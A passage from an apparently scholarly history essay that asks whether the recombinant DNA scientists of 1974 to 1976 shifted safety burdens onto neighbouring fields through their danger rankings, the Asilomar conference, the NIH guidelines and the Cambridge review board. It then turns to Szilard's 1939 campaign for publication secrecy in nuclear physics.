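The idea of a cheapest cost avoider works best when one party's precautions would be enough. Schäfer and Schönenberger distinguish these cases from accidents in which both parties need to take care, and many research hazards probably belong to the second kind. For example, a laboratory may need good containment while nearby hospitals also watch for unusual infections, in which case it would be a mistake to ask which of them should do everything.

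In an example from Schäfer and Schönenberger, an activity is worth 100 to the person doing it. That person spends 40 on precautions, the potential victim spends 30, and the expected cost of accidents is still 50. The total cost is 120, so the activity is not worth doing. But someone who has to pay for every accident will do it anyway, because they don't pay the victim's 30 and so expect a profit of 10 (100 minus 40 minus 50). A research field could therefore accept full liability for its accidents and still leave its neighbours paying for protection against work that should not go ahead.

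A more sweeping objection is that nobody can identify the cheapest cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises the economist Mario Rizzo's argument that courts cannot do it because technology changes too unpredictably and social cost is too hard to measure objectively. This is a serious problem for anyone who needs exact figures, but to test for a burden shift it is often enough to know which field's cost is lower. In the invented example, A should take the precaution whether B's cost is 11 or 300. If the two costs are close, or nobody has estimated them, the investigator cannot rule out prevention cost as the explanation.

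### Three hard cases

Some fields restrict their own work more than anyone else's. The 1974 moratorium covered the kind of experiment that Berg, its chief author, had planned to do, which is good evidence against a burden shift. But a field can be strict in one rule and lenient in another, so each danger line needs its own test. It also matters whether the field gave up anything it wanted, which research plans and grant applications from before the rule can show.

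A neighbouring field may also take on work voluntarily, as some companies that make DNA to order have done by screening their customers' requests. Volunteers choose what they do themselves, but they may have had no say in where another field set the limits of its responsibility, which left the job undone. Whether anyone offered to pay them, and what happened to those who refused, can help show how free their choice was. If a company could have declined without losing customers or inviting regulation, its choice seems free. Berg doubted that the biotechnology companies following the NIH guidelines had that freedom.

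The most awkward case is a line that is both self-serving and correct. It is not a burden shift, because the evidence about risk or the cost of prevention supports it, but the motives of the people who drew it are still a reason to check their arguments carefully. Calabresi and Melamed gave the example of zoning rules that preserve open space, supposedly for the benefit of the poor, while making suburban housing more expensive. The poor might really be happier with more open space, and existing suburban residents might have wanted the rules for other reasons.

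Documents about motive can also seem to prove more than they do. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one interested observer expected and is no direct evidence of what the commission did. A private letter in which a scientist hopes that a rule will spare a favourite experiment would have the same limits, so the investigator would still need to compare the rule with the risks.

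Anyone doing that comparison may have a stake in the answer. An article in the online magazine ProMarket listed a lack of measures for identifying capture, and of qualified people who could apply them without bias, among the obstacles to preventing it. Members of the field that wrote a rule know best why it exists, and members of the neighbouring field know best how it burdens them, but each group would prefer a different answer. It is better to judge each condition separately as met, not met or unknown than to give a single score, which would hide their disagreements. It also helps to cite the documents behind each judgement so that people from both fields can challenge it.

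## Ranking experiments by danger: recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

The recombinant DNA scientists ranked experiments by danger three times in two years: in the moratorium letter, at Asilomar and in the NIH guidelines. An investigator can compare each ranking with the work its drafters were doing at the time. The scientists left good documents for this comparison, including draft reports, a signed dissent and recordings of their debates.

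### Berg's experiment with a monkey virus

Berg began studying animal viruses in the late 1960s, during a sabbatical in the virologist Renato Dulbecco's laboratory. According to Fredrickson, Berg wondered whether SV40 could carry a foreign gene into animal cells, as some viruses carry genes between bacteria. His group planned to join SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes two uses for the hybrid. David Jackson, a postdoctoral fellow, wanted to see whether bacterial genes would work in animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, wanted to put the viral genes into *E. coli* so that the bacteria would make enough copies for her to study how the genes caused tumours.

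Pollack made the telephone call after Mertz described the plan in a summer class he was teaching at Cold Spring Harbor. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and Pollack feared that *E. coli* would carry its genes into the human gut. Millions of people had already received early polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 from the monkey kidney cells in which manufacturers grew it. Tumour virus specialists who met at Asilomar in January 1973 found no sign of a change in the recipients' cancer rates, although a fuller search was plainly necessary. This was some reassurance, but exposure to the virus could not show what would happen if gut bacteria kept copying its genes.

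Berg was annoyed and argued with Pollack, then consulted colleagues. Grace quotes David Baltimore recalling that they thought the chance of harm was small but could not argue that it was zero. In the autumn Berg postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. Mertz had already decided against it because she did not want to be responsible for even a one-in-10<sup>30</sup> chance of disaster.

Berg stopped without being told to by any funder or official, but he gave up only that step. His group still built the hybrid molecule in 1972, and in the summer of 1973 another of his students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer to put toad DNA into *E. coli*.

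### What the 1974 letter deferred

Berg's committee planned its letter at a one-day meeting at MIT in April 1974. Cohen, who studied plasmids, had asked to join, and Berg had reportedly refused because the members were to be cancer researchers. Cohen arrived at MIT a day late and learned that no plasmid expert had attended. He worried that the committee would single out his field and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's letter. Boyer, Ronald Davis and David Hogness also signed, bringing the number of signers to eleven.

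The letter, which Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, treated three classes of experiment differently.

| Experiment | Request | Signers' own work |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1: plasmids that give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins | Defer, except for combinations of resistance already found on plasmids in nature | Cohen and Boyer had joined two resistance plasmids in *E. coli* |
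| Type 2: DNA from animal viruses, joined to plasmids or to other viral DNA | Defer | Berg and Daniel Nathans studied SV40 |
| DNA from animal cells, joined to plasmids or to viruses that infect bacteria | Plans to be "carefully weighed" | Cohen and Boyer had copied toad DNA; Hogness, Davis and Boyer had unpublished work on fruit-fly DNA |

The tumour-virus researchers placed the broadest restriction on themselves, since Type 2 covered any segment of any animal virus's DNA, with no exceptions. The exception in Type 1 is reasonable on safety grounds, because a laboratory plasmid adds little danger if hospitals already face the same combination of resistances. It also allowed plasmid researchers to continue some of their work. Cohen and a colleague had recently moved plasmid genes into *E. coli* from *Staphylococcus aureus*, an unrelated bacterium, as Cohen recounted in *The Manipulation of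 Genes*. Whether they could do more such work would now depend on which resistances the receiving bacteria already had.

The mild treatment of animal DNA is the hardest part of the letter to defend. Berg and colleagues warned that many animal cells contain DNA sequences also found in tumour viruses. A random piece of animal DNA might therefore carry a tumour gene into gut bacteria, which was the fear behind Type 2. Richard Roblin, who drafted the letter, later explained the difference by saying that scientists had some idea of how a tumour virus might behave inside a bacterium but no idea how an unknown piece of DNA would. Roblin thought that caution should be based on knowledge rather than ignorance. Someone more cautious could easily argue that unknown DNA called for stricter treatment.

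According to Grace, the committee kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it. It is harder to establish whether self-interest was also a motive. The four signers who worked on toad and fruit-fly DNA had the most to gain from mild wording, but they joined after the April meeting and may have had little influence on the wording.

One of the strongest replies to the letter came from Roy Curtiss, a plasmid researcher at the University of Alabama who had no part in writing it. In August 1974 he sent the signers a 16-page memorandum and distributed hundreds of copies to other molecular biologists. He promised to stop the Type 1 experiments already under way in his laboratory and not to begin any of Type 2, and he argued for tightening some of the limits.

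### Three panels assess their own work

For Asilomar, the organisers asked a panel of specialists in each area to choose the speakers and propose the rules. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explained in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they wanted the most relevant science and a frank analysis of the risks. As a result, each panel ranked experiments that its own members did or hoped to do.

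Richard Novick chaired the five-member plasmid panel, which included Cohen and Curtiss and wrote *Proposed Guidelines on Potential Biohazards Associated with Experiments Involving Genetically Altered Microorganisms*. The report was very conservative, even though Cohen had an unusual reason to want light rules. In November 1974 Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique that he and Boyer had developed. The report set out six classes of hazard, which the other specialists then argued about, and gave detailed instructions for designing and monitoring experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had discovered how bacteria mate, worried that these rules would become law. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions.

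The panel's strictness may have come partly from inexperience. Ephraim Anderson, the British expert on drug resistance, asked its members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had probably all done too little of this work. The members also favoured solutions based on what they knew. Researchers who worked with lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, thought the panel had paid too much attention to weakened plasmids as carriers for foreign DNA, and stayed up that night designing a weakened version of lambda.

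The animal-virus panel, under Aaron Shatkin, was more relaxed. Its members had misunderstood the timetable and wrote their report after dinner on the Sunday before the conference opened. *Preparation and Use of Recombinant Molecules Involving Animal Virus Genomes* (Bishop, Jackson and colleagues, 1975) begins with the benefits of the research, which the organisers had asked speakers to play down. The panel thought the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses were sufficient and expected the vast majority of experiments to be moderate-risk. Highly dangerous viruses such as smallpox would need the institute's strictest precautions.

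The same panel pointed out that ordinary cells probably contain sequences similar to viral genes, including genes linked to cancer, and applied its recommendations to DNA from mammalian cells as well as from viruses. This was convenient for virologists because it suggested that their material was not uniquely dangerous. The panel was also right about ordinary cells. Michael Bishop, one of its members, later shared a Nobel Prize for showing that a cancer gene in a chicken virus had come from normal cells.

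Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, refused to sign. He had worried since at least 1971 about his own hybrids of SV40 and adenovirus, a virus that causes respiratory infections. When Watson demanded samples that summer, Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the hazards and take precautions first. The NIH eventually adopted such agreements, but some of the scientists who signed them broke them. At Asilomar, Lewis wrote that the risks of using the new technique widely on animal viruses exceeded the rewards. He wanted researchers to develop and test safer carriers first, then begin with harmless regions of the less dangerous viruses.

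Within days Lewis's colleagues had moved some way towards his position. In an addendum that he also signed, the panel divided the work according to where the DNA would grow. Putting viral DNA into bacteria would require both moderate-risk laboratories and a safe carrier. The virologists said that they lacked the expertise to judge which carriers were safe, and left that to another panel. This gave plasmid and phage researchers more work, but they knew far more about bacteria and could presumably do it with less effort.

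The third panel, under Donald Brown, considered DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. It was mainly concerned with "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher breaks up all of an organism's DNA and puts the pieces into bacteria without knowing what most of them do. Brenner, Brown and colleagues (1975), in *Cloned Eukaryotic DNA*, placed all such experiments in "Class 3 or higher" on the plasmid panel's six-class scale, and admitted that the definition of Class 3 left much to the investigator's discretion. Some members had wanted to put certain experiments in Class 6, the highest, but the panel decided that this would be hard to carry out. Fredrickson's history mistakenly puts every shotgun experiment in that class.

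Hogness and Davis signed this report, so they helped restrict the kind of work that the 1974 letter had only asked them to weigh carefully. The panel also reversed Roblin's reasoning. It doubted that bacteria would usually express animal genes correctly, but it put the experiments in high classes because nobody knew whether they would.

The virologists and Brown's panel disagreed about which method was more dangerous, and each group asked for more protection against the one it used less. Brown's panel, most of whose experience was with growing DNA in bacteria, thought that a given piece of DNA would probably be more hazardous if an animal virus carried it into animal cells, because the virus would deliver it straight to the type of cell that researchers most wanted to keep it out of. The virologists thought that sealed laboratories were enough for such experiments, but wanted weakened carriers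 as well whenever anyone put animal DNA into bacteria. They replied in effect that the combinations made with viruses occur in nature and that an infected person's immune system would respond to them, whereas bacteria would take the genes somewhere new.

### Four levels of containment and a vote

The organisers combined the panels' proposals overnight into a provisional statement. The version they published after the conference, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), matched experiments to four levels of containment.

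| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Putting random pieces of fruit-fly DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves, low air pressure to keep germs in, weakened bacteria and carriers | Putting tumour-virus DNA into bacteria |
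| High | Air locks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and carriers | Giving a highly virulent human pathogen resistance to a useful antibiotic |

They still deferred a few experiments altogether, such as those with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous organisms.

The signers' own projects received fairly lenient rankings. Researchers could work with toad and fruit-fly DNA in low-risk laboratories if they used the safest carriers available, and much plasmid work needed only minimal containment. Mammal and bird DNA was placed in the moderate-risk class with viral DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This is a plausible biological reason for treating monkey DNA differently from toad DNA. The classification also addresses part of the objection to the 1974 letter, since the organisers now treated the animal DNA most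 likely to contain such viruses much as they treated the viruses themselves.

The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote on the final morning because they expected to lose. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist on the organising committee, forced one by proposing that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". A large majority agreed. Participants disagreed more over individual classes of experiment, and one shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his panel's statement. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document. Only four or five people voted against it.

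Watson, Lederberg and Cohen were three of the opponents, and two others who worked with lambda later said they had also voted no. Cohen objected that he could not support wording he had not seen. The size of the majority may exaggerate the agreement. Anderson, one of the fiercest critics, voted yes because he had not had time to think the issues through. The organisers then redrafted the text, and Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had wanted more caution, complained that the final version differed in several significant ways from what people had voted on.

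### Tumour viruses under the 1976 guidelines

The NIH's advisory committee took another sixteen months to turn the Asilomar statement into full guidelines. Forty-eight biologists petitioned against a July 1975 draft because they thought it substantially lowered safety standards. The committee reconsidered, and the final rules were stricter on animal viruses than the Asilomar statement.

*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes four levels of laboratory and three levels of weakened bacteria. The laboratories ranged from P1, with ordinary good practice, to P4, with maximum isolation. The bacteria ranged from EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3, which researchers had to test in animals as well as in the laboratory. To put animal-virus DNA into *E. coli*, an experimenter needed either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a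 P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so researchers could do this work only in one of the few P4 laboratories.

Researchers on fruit flies needed only P2 and EK1, which many more of them could manage. Even more oddly, a tumour virologist could grow whole SV40, which infects human cells, under conditions equivalent to P2, but needed P4 to put a fragment of its DNA into a weakened bacterium. The virologists' own addendum at Asilomar gave a possible reason, that bacteria might take viral genes to places the virus could not reach. Still, the size of the gap reflects how much more weight the committee gave to an unknown danger than to a familiar one.

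The guidelines prohibited some experiments even in P4 laboratories, including work with DNA from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk, such as the feline leukaemia virus. They also set stricter rules for using SV40 to carry genes into animal cells than for using polyoma, a similar mouse virus, because SV40 infects people and polyoma apparently does not. A British working party issued guidelines in the same month that banned no experiment outright.

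Tumour virologists mainly lost time. Those who wanted to copy viral genes in bacteria faced the moratorium from July 1974, then a wait for suitably weakened bacteria, and then a shortage of P4 laboratories. Since the rules stayed largely unchanged until the end of 1978, the delay could last four and a half years. Virologists had also foreseen a financial problem. At the tumour-virus meeting in January 1973, Watson said that the National Cancer Institute must either pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless.

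The tumour-virus researchers who raised the alarm also lost scientific credit by giving up work, while people in a neighbouring specialty gained from experiments they were still free to do. Mertz lost what she had considered a very good thesis project. Cohen and Boyer, who had gone ahead with plasmids and toad DNA, eventually obtained the patents on the method.

### Judging one's own experiments

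Berg and Watson both noticed that scientists at Asilomar trusted their own experiments more than other people's. Berg called this self-serving and said that everyone wanted to draw a circle around their own work and declare it pure.

Grace lists Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, as a third witness. In a 1975 interview, Singer said that younger scientists at the 1973 New Hampshire conference were more likely to raise broad social questions, except for those who mainly did the research under discussion. Her remark is weaker evidence because people can keep quiet about social questions without believing that their experiments are safe.

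Pollack's testimony is the most persuasive because it counts against him. He said he was free to worry about tumour-virus genes because his career did not depend on the new technique. If he had been using it, he said, he would probably have found a way to justify himself. He said "a shade comes over your eyes" when a problem affects your own work.

Grace doubts that the innocent explanation, that scientists knew their own material best, is enough. If it were, these well-informed specialists could have settled their differences quickly by talking. But she allows that they may have judged their own work sensibly and feared everyone else's too much. The disagreement between the virologists and Brown's panel fits either version. Grace also mentions that leading scientists became more worried once less skilled colleagues could join DNA molecules, which also fits both. The leading scientists may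 have been protecting their monopoly or been right that beginners have more accidents.

Researchers who sincerely trust the work they know can still write rules that are too strict for neighbouring fields. The plasmid panel is the best evidence that this did not have to happen, because its members knew their own experiments well and proposed strict rules for them.

### Was the ranking a burden shift?

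Whether the limits shifted a burden onto neighbouring fields depends first on who counts as a neighbour. Berg had trained as a biochemist and learned virology from Dulbecco, Nathans used bacterial enzymes to cut up SV40, and all of the specialties relied heavily on the NIH for money. The specialties look more like branches of one community than separate fields. On that view, the community imposed the limits on itself and shifted no burden.

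Treating the branches as separate fields gives the critics' argument a fairer test. In April 1974 tumour-virus researchers dominated the committee, and plasmid researchers were the neighbours. The committee at first left them out, and it wrote a rule that burdened them. But it also restricted its own comparable work, since Type 2 was broader than Type 1. The plasmid researchers also gained some say before publication, when Cohen threatened to write his own letter.

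By 1976 the positions had changed, and tumour virologists faced the heaviest restrictions. The NIH committee included Hogness, who worked on fruit flies; Curtiss, who worked on plasmids; and a lambda specialist. But the tumour virologists also had a say, because they had written their own proposals at Asilomar and the chief of Lewis's laboratory sat on the NIH committee. No one showed that fruit-fly DNA was as risky as DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters and infects people. The evidence about risk supports treating the two differently, though perhaps not by as much as the gap between P2 and P4.

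The case for a burden shift therefore fails on either view. Berg's decision in 1971 is also hard to explain with the theory of boundary-work, because he stopped an experiment he wanted to do before any legislator or funder had threatened him. The strict rules of 1975 are weaker evidence of selflessness, since by then the scientists had good reason to fear outside control. Even so, a wish to keep legislators away does not explain why Curtiss abandoned his experiments within weeks of the letter and asked for tighter limits than it proposed.

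## Questions left off the agenda: what recombinant DNA scientists left to others

The rankings of 1974 to 1976 compared recombinant DNA experiments with one another. People who decide which experiments count as dangerous can also protect their field through agenda exclusion, which means leaving out questions whose answers might restrict their own work or give them a duty. Comparing the ranked experiments will not reveal these omissions. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, drew on a similar idea from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who argued in the 1960s that power includes the ability to keep an issue from coming up for decision.

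Every meeting leaves out most subjects, so an omission is evidence of agenda exclusion only if the authors knew about the question, could have acted on it at the time and stood to lose by asking it.

### Weapons, commerce and social effects

The organisers of Asilomar knew about the wider questions. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where Berg and about 80 others discussed the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering over beer until midnight. Berg had also been writing to the bioethicist Leon Kass about the moral issues, according to Yi. By 1973 the subject was familiar enough that a medical magazine tried to reassure its readers about "human genetic engineering", as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts.

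At the conference, the scientists discussed laboratory accidents. In his lecture slides, *Asilomar*, Baltimore (2017) recalled that they left human gene alteration and biological warfare for the future, and summed up the meeting as "Science ruled." In the published conference statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later. They also deferred experiments with more than 10 litres of culture if the product could be harmful, but did not discuss who would supervise companies.

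Baltimore and Berg had practical reasons for this narrow scope. No international body could make countries follow the guidelines, so the scientists had to agree to them voluntarily. Baltimore told the opening session that if they failed to reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. Biologists could at least argue from shared evidence about whether a bacterium might escape, but Berg later wrote in *Nature* that a conference on questions that divide people by religion and ethics would be doomed to acrimony and stalemate. He also argued that safety was the reason for the meeting and that the other uses were still far off.

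Berg was right about gene therapy. In February 1990, 15 years after Asilomar, the NIH's advisory committee was still considering whether to extend an experiment that put a marker gene into patients. His argument about commerce was weaker, because Stanford had applied for its patent three months before the conference, and Fredrickson's list of participants includes scientists from Merck and General Electric.

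Governments had already negotiated a treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regretted the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against such weapons and would have understood the threat better than most participants. Still, the biologists at Asilomar could probably have done little about a programme that a government was hiding. The AI researchers who met at Asilomar in 2017 did include weapons in their principles.

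### Testing whether the bacteria could survive

The scientists most needed outside help to find out how their bacteria would behave after an escape. Berg and colleagues admitted that they knew little about whether laboratory strains could survive in the outside world, and even less about whether added DNA would help them survive. They wrote that molecular biologists generally "do not undertake these experiments" and would need to work with groups skilled in bacterial infection or microbial ecology. The same sentence appears in their hand-corrected draft, and although they revised some of the wording around it before publication, they did not soften the admission.

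In both versions, they insisted that somebody must plan and carry out this research, and said that having the results before large-scale use would be particularly important. They did not say who would do the research or pay for it. The 1974 moratorium letter was clearer, since its signers asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards.

A few specialists in infection did attend. The conference programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists a session on the ecology of gut bacteria immediately after Berg's opening talk. The speakers included Stanley Falkow, who had medical training, and Ephraim Anderson, who worked for Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service. Anderson and William Smith, from a British poultry research station, had studied what happens when people swallow *E. coli*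 K-12, the standard laboratory strain, which descends from a sample taken from a Stanford patient in the 1920s. They reported a low risk that it would pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

Anderson remained scornful of the conference and later called the participants "innocents abroad" because so few of them had handled dangerous organisms. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who voted against the statement, thought the meeting lacked ecologists. The plasmid panel had estimated how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but by Fredrickson's account the debate moved too fast for the others to take this in.

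The NIH paid for some of the later testing. It supported a workshop in La Jolla, California, in December 1975 on designing and testing safer bacteria, and another in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Sherwood Gorbach, an infectious-disease specialist who chaired the Falmouth meeting, wrote to the NIH in July that inserting DNA could not make K-12 cause epidemics. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, dates the dismissal of this hazard to that meeting.

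If the molecular biologists were trying to protect their own work by leaving these questions to others, they chose badly. Anderson and Smith's evidence was reassuring, and taking it more seriously in 1975 might have spared the biologists years under strict rules.

### Was the consensus on safety political?

Wright argues that the controversy ended because of pressure from social interests, including governments, companies and scientists, not because anyone had resolved the technical problems. She had herself raised the alarm about plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory at the University of Michigan, where she was on the faculty.

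The Falmouth finding gives her argument some support because it covered only one strain and one kind of harm, while the public debate was broader. It did not rule out that a laboratory worker might fall ill without infecting anyone else, or that K-12 might pass its new DNA to hardier bacteria. Gorbach sent the letter in July 1977, but the workshop's papers did not appear in a journal until May 1978. By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to control the research, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Scientists who opposed those bills had a strong reason to publicise a reassuring result before others could examine the evidence.

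Wright also compared the United States with Britain, where the government's advisory group included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. British and American policy differed from 1976 to 1978, then became similar again as both countries loosened their controls. Wright attributed this to commercial pressure and fears of falling behind other countries. However, the same reassuring evidence reached both countries at about the same time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that evidence from the effects of commercial pressure and international competition.

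The main reply to Wright is that the consensus turned out to be right. Baltimore wrote in 2017 that no danger had materialised and that the guidelines now looked too strict, and Berg and Singer had said much the same in 1995. Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge Asilomar by this later record, because nobody had it in 1975. But the record is good evidence that relaxing the guidelines was safe, whatever the reason for doing so. Wright may still be right about why people stopped arguing in the late 1970s, even though the risks were as small as the scientists said.

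### Laboratory staff and the Cambridge review board

Berg and colleagues made the head of each laboratory responsible for warning staff about hazards, and recommended training and regular health checks, but did not say who would ensure this happened. In spring 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, reports that the survey drew attention to poor training, a lack of clean places to eat, missing occupational health services and the need for someone to enforce safety practices. The group had sent the Asilomar conference an open letter asking for public participation, but the conference never formally discussed it. Berg had invited one of the letter's signers, Jonathan Beckwith, though he did not attend.

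Harvard's plans for a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment, brought the city of Cambridge into the dispute that summer. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor, asked whether the work would be safer in a P4 laboratory far from any town. Scheffler sees this as the moment recombinant DNA became a question of public health for a particular place. It also gave the city a legal basis to act, because Massachusetts towns had broad powers to prevent threats to health. The council halted the research for three months and appointed a review board of residents. In *Dealing With Experts*, an article in the magazine of Science for the People, Park and Thacher (1977) say the halt lasted six months.

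The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians and an engineer, none of whom had a stake in recombinant DNA. They heard 75 hours of testimony, by Park and Thacher's count. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research continue under rules stricter than the NIH's, with monitoring of workers' health and a city biohazards committee. The ordinance that followed banned P4 research. The board also wanted the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry and keep a register of laboratory workers, so that doctors could look for diseases that take years to appear.

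Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who sat on the board, took the result as proof that ordinary citizens could judge a technical dispute. The board wrote that such decisions must not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". But it also called the philosophical issues of genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge", so it left out much the same ethical questions as Asilomar had. A group may need a narrow agenda to finish its work, even when its members have no research to protect.

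These local burdens also fell on the universities. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that Cambridge prohibited research he wanted to do, even though the NIH allowed it. Harvard biologists had to borrow space at MIT, Cold Spring Harbor or farther away until their own laboratory was ready.

### Companies learn to like the rules

Congress never passed a law extending the NIH guidelines to companies, so cities had to decide what to ask of the new biotechnology firms. Biogen, the first to choose Cambridge, worked with the city on a revised ordinance in 1981 that made companies pay for their own health and environmental safeguards. Residents worried about waste leaking from wooden sewer pipes more than 100 years old, and Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before disposal. After a technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in June 1982, the company's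 president took water samples from sewer drains.

Genetics Institute regretted trying to set up where there were no rules. It first considered Somerville, a neighbour of Cambridge that had no ordinance, and about 200 residents turned up to question the plan. The firm then opened in Boston, where it met more opposition and had no room for manufacturing, before moving to Cambridge in 1982. Scheffler found that companies came to value strict but settled regulations, because a sudden local dispute could ruin a construction schedule. Lenders worried about this too, and some asked the Cambridge biohazards committee for proof that a firm had its approvals. By 2024 about 90 communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, some with industry encouragement.

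This evidence comes from firms with a special reason to accept the rules, since their founders wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. In California, Genentech and Cetus looked for more lenient towns. Scheffler's study shows that companies preferred known rules to unpredictable opposition, but it doesn't show that they preferred a town with rules to a welcoming town without them.

### Did leaving these questions out shift a burden?

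Krimsky's criticisms of Asilomar, which Fredrickson summarises, concerned who took part, how they reached decisions and what they could discuss. The organisers could have asked health organisations for nominations, sought help from environmental groups and invited people concerned with workers' health. Krimsky admitted that opening up the meeting risked losing control of the issues. Berg's defence rests on the same risk, so he and Krimsky differ mainly over whether it was worth taking. Hurlbut makes a deeper objection, that when scientists decide which risks deserve discussion, they also decide what the public's concerns should be, and lawmakers can only react. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, had told the participants much the same thing, that society, rather than the meeting, should weigh risks against benefits.

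These are good reasons to want a broader meeting, but a burden has shifted only if a neighbouring field had to take on what the recombinant DNA scientists avoided. The two most likely candidates are the specialists who tested the bacteria and the companies that had to meet the cities' requirements.

| Condition | Infection specialists | Biotechnology companies |
|---|---|---|
| The community wrote the line | Met | Met |
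| It spared its own comparable work | Not met: its experiments faced strict containment | Not met: universities faced the NIH rules first |
| The neighbour bore a real cost | Unknown: the NIH paid for some of the work | Unknown: firms paid for safeguards but gained stability |
| The neighbour had little say | Not met: a few spoke at Asilomar | Not met: some attended, and Biogen helped shape the Cambridge ordinance |
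| Neither risk nor prevention cost explains the line | Not met: they had the skills to test more cheaply | Unknown: nobody appears to have compared the costs |

Several of the companies' founders also belonged to the community that had written the rules, so any burden on their firms fell partly on that community. Walter Gilbert of Biogen and Mark Ptashne of Genetics Institute were both Harvard scientists, and Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech.

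City health officials have a better claim to be the neglected neighbours. They took no part in Asilomar, and the gap in the NIH guidelines left them to inspect companies and answer frightened residents. But they could impose their own rules on the scientists, and in Cambridge they made the companies pay for compliance. The scientists left the supervision of commercial work off their agenda when they had reason to know such work was coming, but the record does not show that this spared them a comparable burden.

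## Controlling publication and materials: nuclear physics

The recombinant DNA scientists limited their experiments but went on publishing the results. In 1939, nuclear physicists tried to control publication instead. Their work on uranium put nobody outside the laboratory at risk, but a published measurement could help a hostile government build a bomb.

### Szilard's campaign of 1939

A neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split more nuclei, and the chain reaction may grow into an explosion. The number of neutrons released per split was therefore the most important figure.

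Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. In 1935 he proposed to an Oxford physicist that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected Szilard of wanting to make money from the patent.

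After the discovery of fission, Szilard took the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He suggested that physicists might need to stop publishing, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and described his own work on fission without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after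 German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them.

Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris at the end of March with a more detailed proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr agreed to the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

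Joliot's group refused, for several reasons that Weart pieced together from letters and interviews:

- Joliot believed in open science and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- The request seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and the French doubted that everyone would comply.
- If rivals published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb.
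- An American news service had wrongly reported that a Washington laboratory had already announced the same discovery.

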